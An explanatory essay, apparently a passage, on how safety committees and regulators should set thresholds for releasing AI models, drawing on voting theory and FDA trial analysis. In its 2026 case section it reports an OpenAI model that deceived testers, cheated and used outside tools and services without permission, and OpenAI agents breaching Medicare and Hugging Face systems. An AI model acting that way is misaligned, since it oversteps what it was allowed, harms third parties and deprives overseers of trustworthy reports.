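An executive who thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal should follow the same rule as one who thinks it is 190 times as bad. Nitzan and Paroush also showed that a decision-maker should ignore the panel if one error is bad enough compared with the other. Here, if a wrong release is more than about 12.8 million times as bad, the committee should refuse even if all nine people vote "safe".

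One vote still makes a real difference to the results. With a thousand models, 20 of them harmful, the two bars perform like this:

| "Unsafe" votes needed | Harmful models released | Safe models refused | Loss if the ratio is 99 | Loss if the ratio is 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 19 | 58 | 410 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 84 | 90 | 145 |

Some voters deserve more weight than others. If one person is right 99% of the time and the other eight are each right 60% of the time, the committee with the 1% threshold should do whatever the first person says, even when all eight disagree.

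Nitzan and Paroush assumed that each voter is equally good at recognising harmful models and safe ones. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived a more general rule without that assumption, which changes the result when voters are cautious. Suppose each of the nine members votes "unsafe" on 95% of harmful models but also on 40% of safe ones. An "unsafe" vote then multiplies the odds of harm by only 2.4, whereas a "safe" vote divides them by 12. With a 1% threshold, the committee should now refuse a model only if at least seven members vote "unsafe". If it kept the five-vote bar, it would refuse 27% of safe models instead of 2.5%, because it would be adding caution to votes that are already cautious.

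### Votes based on the same evidence

All of this assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently. If all nine have read the same test report, which is right 80% of the time, and repeat its conclusion, their votes provide no more information than a single vote. A unanimous "safe" then lowers the risk from 2% to 0.51%, whereas with independent voters it would lower it to less than one in ten million.

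The cost ratio then matters far more than it did with an independent panel, where higher stakes changed the number of "safe" votes required by only one. A committee with a 1% threshold should release the model if everyone says "safe". One with a 0.1% threshold should refuse whatever the panel says, because the panel can't bring the risk below 0.51%.

Now suppose the nine people work in three teams of three, and each team runs its own test and votes as a block. The committee then has only three independent votes. It should refuse release if at least two teams object under a 1% threshold, or if at least one objects under a 0.1% threshold. A committee that treated all nine votes as independent would wait for four "unsafe" votes under the 0.1% threshold. If one team objected, the committee would count only three and release a model with a 0.51% risk, about five times what it meant to accept.

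For a high-stakes decision, a second independent test may therefore be worth more than a long argument about whether the ratio is 100 or 1,000.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

Drug regulators also have to weigh two kinds of error: approving a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or rejecting one that does work. They usually limit the chance of the first error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what limit would do patients the least harm overall.

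Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the analysis, set out the calculation in detail. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depends on how severe the disease is for the average patient:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of patients)

The same formula puts the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, based on the side effects of medical treatment in the United States. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of the drugs in trials work. They also counted harm during the trial, because the people who take an ineffective drug suffer its side effects and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone. They then chose the trial size and pass mark that minimized expected harm.

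| Disease | Severity | US patients | Best limit on approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185,000 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% limit is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The published version puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the standard and found that a typical trial with the 2.5% limit would be the best choice only for a fairly mild disease with about 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

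The percentages in the table are the chance that an ineffective drug passes, whereas a release threshold is the highest acceptable chance that a drug is ineffective, given the evidence. The threshold formula C/(C + L) gives 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%, for pancreatic cancer. A regulator who accepted these figures should approve a drug that is 90% likely to be ineffective, because trying it harms a dying patient much less than missing a drug that works. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%. Both are far above the 1% that a committee might use for an AI model.

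The analysis has weak points. It assumes that every drug has the same side effects and, by convention, that half of drugs work. But a critic can change either assumption and see how the answer changes, which isn't possible with a flat 2.5%.

Regulators have not moved far in this direction. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers using Bayesian methods to support the main conclusions of drug trials. However, the first design approach it proposes is still to calibrate the trial to the usual error rate, as the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment.

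### Which of these numbers exist for AI?

An AI company that wanted to copy the drug analysis would find most of the inputs missing.

| Input | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong approval | Severity of side effects | Definitions of a disaster, but no average |
| Harm from a wrong refusal | Severity of the disease | Some costs to companies, but not what the public loses |
| People affected | Disease statistics | User numbers, though victims may not be users |
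| Share of bad candidates | Assumed to be half | No record |
| How often the test is wrong | Follows from the size of the trial | Unknown for most safety tests |
| Cost of further testing | Assumed delay per participant | Computing power and staff time |

Companies have begun to publish the last of these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". C should include what everyone else loses as well as these losses to OpenAI.

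Definitions of systemic risk offer a starting point for estimating the harm from a wrong release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are minimums, and a company can't assume that a typical disaster would be close to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's other main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently.

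The definition of serious harm can change the ratio enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back a safe model for a month costs the world $200 million. If serious harm means $1 billion in damage, a wrong release is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, and the threshold is about 17%. If it means a million deaths, and we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion, the ratio is 50,000, and the threshold is 0.002%.

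A committee doesn't have to pick one of these. It can add up the expected losses:

release if (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … < C

where C is multiplied by the chance that the model is safe, which is close to 1 here and makes little difference. With a 2% chance of the $1 billion incident and a 0.01% chance of the $10 trillion one, the expected losses are $20 million and $1 billion. The rarer disaster accounts for nearly all of the case against release. A forecaster who rounds 0.01% down to zero has therefore changed the decision.

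Higher stakes don't always call for a stricter voting rule. In Nitzan and Paroush's rule, the base rate (expressed as odds) and the cost ratio matter only through their product. If one disaster is a thousand times as bad as another but a thousandth as likely, the committee needs about the same number of "unsafe" votes for each.

### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea of what is lost when a release is refused. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to do harder tasks with less human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the expected improvement over its predecessor as major.

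On the other side, OpenAI's tests had found deception and overstepping. For example, the model had used outside tools and services without asking permission, according to Gangwar. OpenAI had reason to take this seriously because, as Stanciuc reports, one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal in June and others had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July.

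Some of the model's benefit and some of its danger came from its persistence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it is also more likely to look for ways around restrictions.

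OpenAI published neither a probability of harm nor an estimate of what users would lose. The loss was probably modest, because users still had GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. The drug analysis likewise gives prostate cancer a low severity partly because good treatments already exist, so rejecting one more drug does less harm. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users may have waited only about a month for a comparable improvement.

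In April 2026 Anthropic took a middle course between releasing and withholding Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations to secure their own software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

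On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed wide access to this level of ability by about two months. It probably did less harm than refusing all access would have, because some defenders of important software, who were among those with most to gain from the restricted model's hacking skills, already had it, though smaller organisations with software to protect had to wait.

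Neither company put a number on how much more harmful one error is than the other, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic or had found its model to be riskier.

### Releasing in stages

OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and most paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

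Staged release helps because a dangerous model does less damage when few people can use it, and the danger may be discovered at that stage. Suppose a full release of a harmful model causes a loss of 99, and 5% of that loss would occur in a small first stage. The company detects 80% of harmful models during the first stage and withdraws them. It never flags a safe model, but delaying access for everyone else causes a loss of 0.2. For a harmful model, the expected loss before counting delay is 4.95 from the first stage plus 20% of the remaining 94.05, or about 23.8.

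| Choice | Loss if harmful | Loss if safe | Expected loss at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 99 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Hold back | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Release in stages | 23.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 |

Staging is the best of the three options when the risk is between about 0.27% and 3.3%. At a 2% risk, the committee would have refused the model if it had faced a yes-or-no choice. Starting the first stage risks losing 23.8 to gain 0.8, a ratio of about 30 to 1, whereas an immediate full release risks losing 99 to gain 1.

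The advantage of staging depends on being able to withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within hours. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 three days after its release, which shows that a wide release can be partly undone. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. If half of the total loss could occur in the first stage, the expected loss from staging at a 2% risk rises to 1.38, and holding back is better.

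Some of the risk also arises before any customer has the model. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while they were still in development, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers research and internal use as well as public release. Withholding a model from release doesn't remove this risk if staff keep using the model, so L shouldn't include it.

A refusal can also be reversible. If the company can release the model next month, a wrong refusal only delays the model's benefit by a month. If this lowers C from 1 to 0.1, the threshold for releasing today falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a risk between those two values, which would have justified release before, now favors waiting.

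Waiting makes sense only if new evidence could change the decision. If a month of testing would expose 80% of harmful models and causes a loss of 0.1 when the model is safe, the expected loss from waiting at a 2% risk is 0.49, half the loss from refusing outright. If the month produces no new evidence, the committee incurs the loss from delay and faces the same choice again. Ten such months cause as much loss as a refusal, even if the committee never decides to refuse.

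### People who can't wait and losses that last

Refusing to approve a drug or release a model can lead to deaths. People notice when a drug harms patients, but nobody can identify the patients whom a rejected drug would have saved. The same would be true if a company withheld a model that could speed up medical research. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that people dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company that could be sued over deaths. An AI company's lawyers may likewise care more about harm that a court could trace to the company than about benefits that people missed.

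Holding models back can also weaken defences. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If attackers already have a model nearly as capable, withholding a better one protects few people and may leave defenders worse off. In that case, C is far larger than a month's lost sales. L is also smaller than it looks, because much of the harm would happen even without the release.

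This argument is strong for a model that offers something no existing model does, but weaker for a modest upgrade such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose users still had its predecessor. The comparison with dying patients is also limited, because a patient who takes a risky drug accepts the danger for a chance to benefit, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly hurt people who never agreed to the release.

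People who fear irreversible harm object to averaging losses over many releases. If a company loses $1 billion in one incident, it can pay compensation and fix the model, and the benefits of later releases can make up for the loss. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody would be in a position to correct the mistake or benefit from later releases.

If the committee treated the loss from a catastrophe as infinite, its risk threshold would be zero and it could never release a model. By the same reasoning, it could never withhold a model that had any chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe. A very large but finite loss avoids this problem, though someone then has to defend the number.

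The argument can do without an exact number, because small risks accumulate. Suppose companies release 100 models, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Every release passes a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To keep the total below 1%, each release would need a risk of about 0.01% or less. The risks may not be independent, and if all 100 models shared one flaw, the total could be much closer to 0.5%. A committee that looks at one model at a time would not know whether the risks were independent. If several companies were releasing models, each could respect its own threshold while nobody was responsible for the total.
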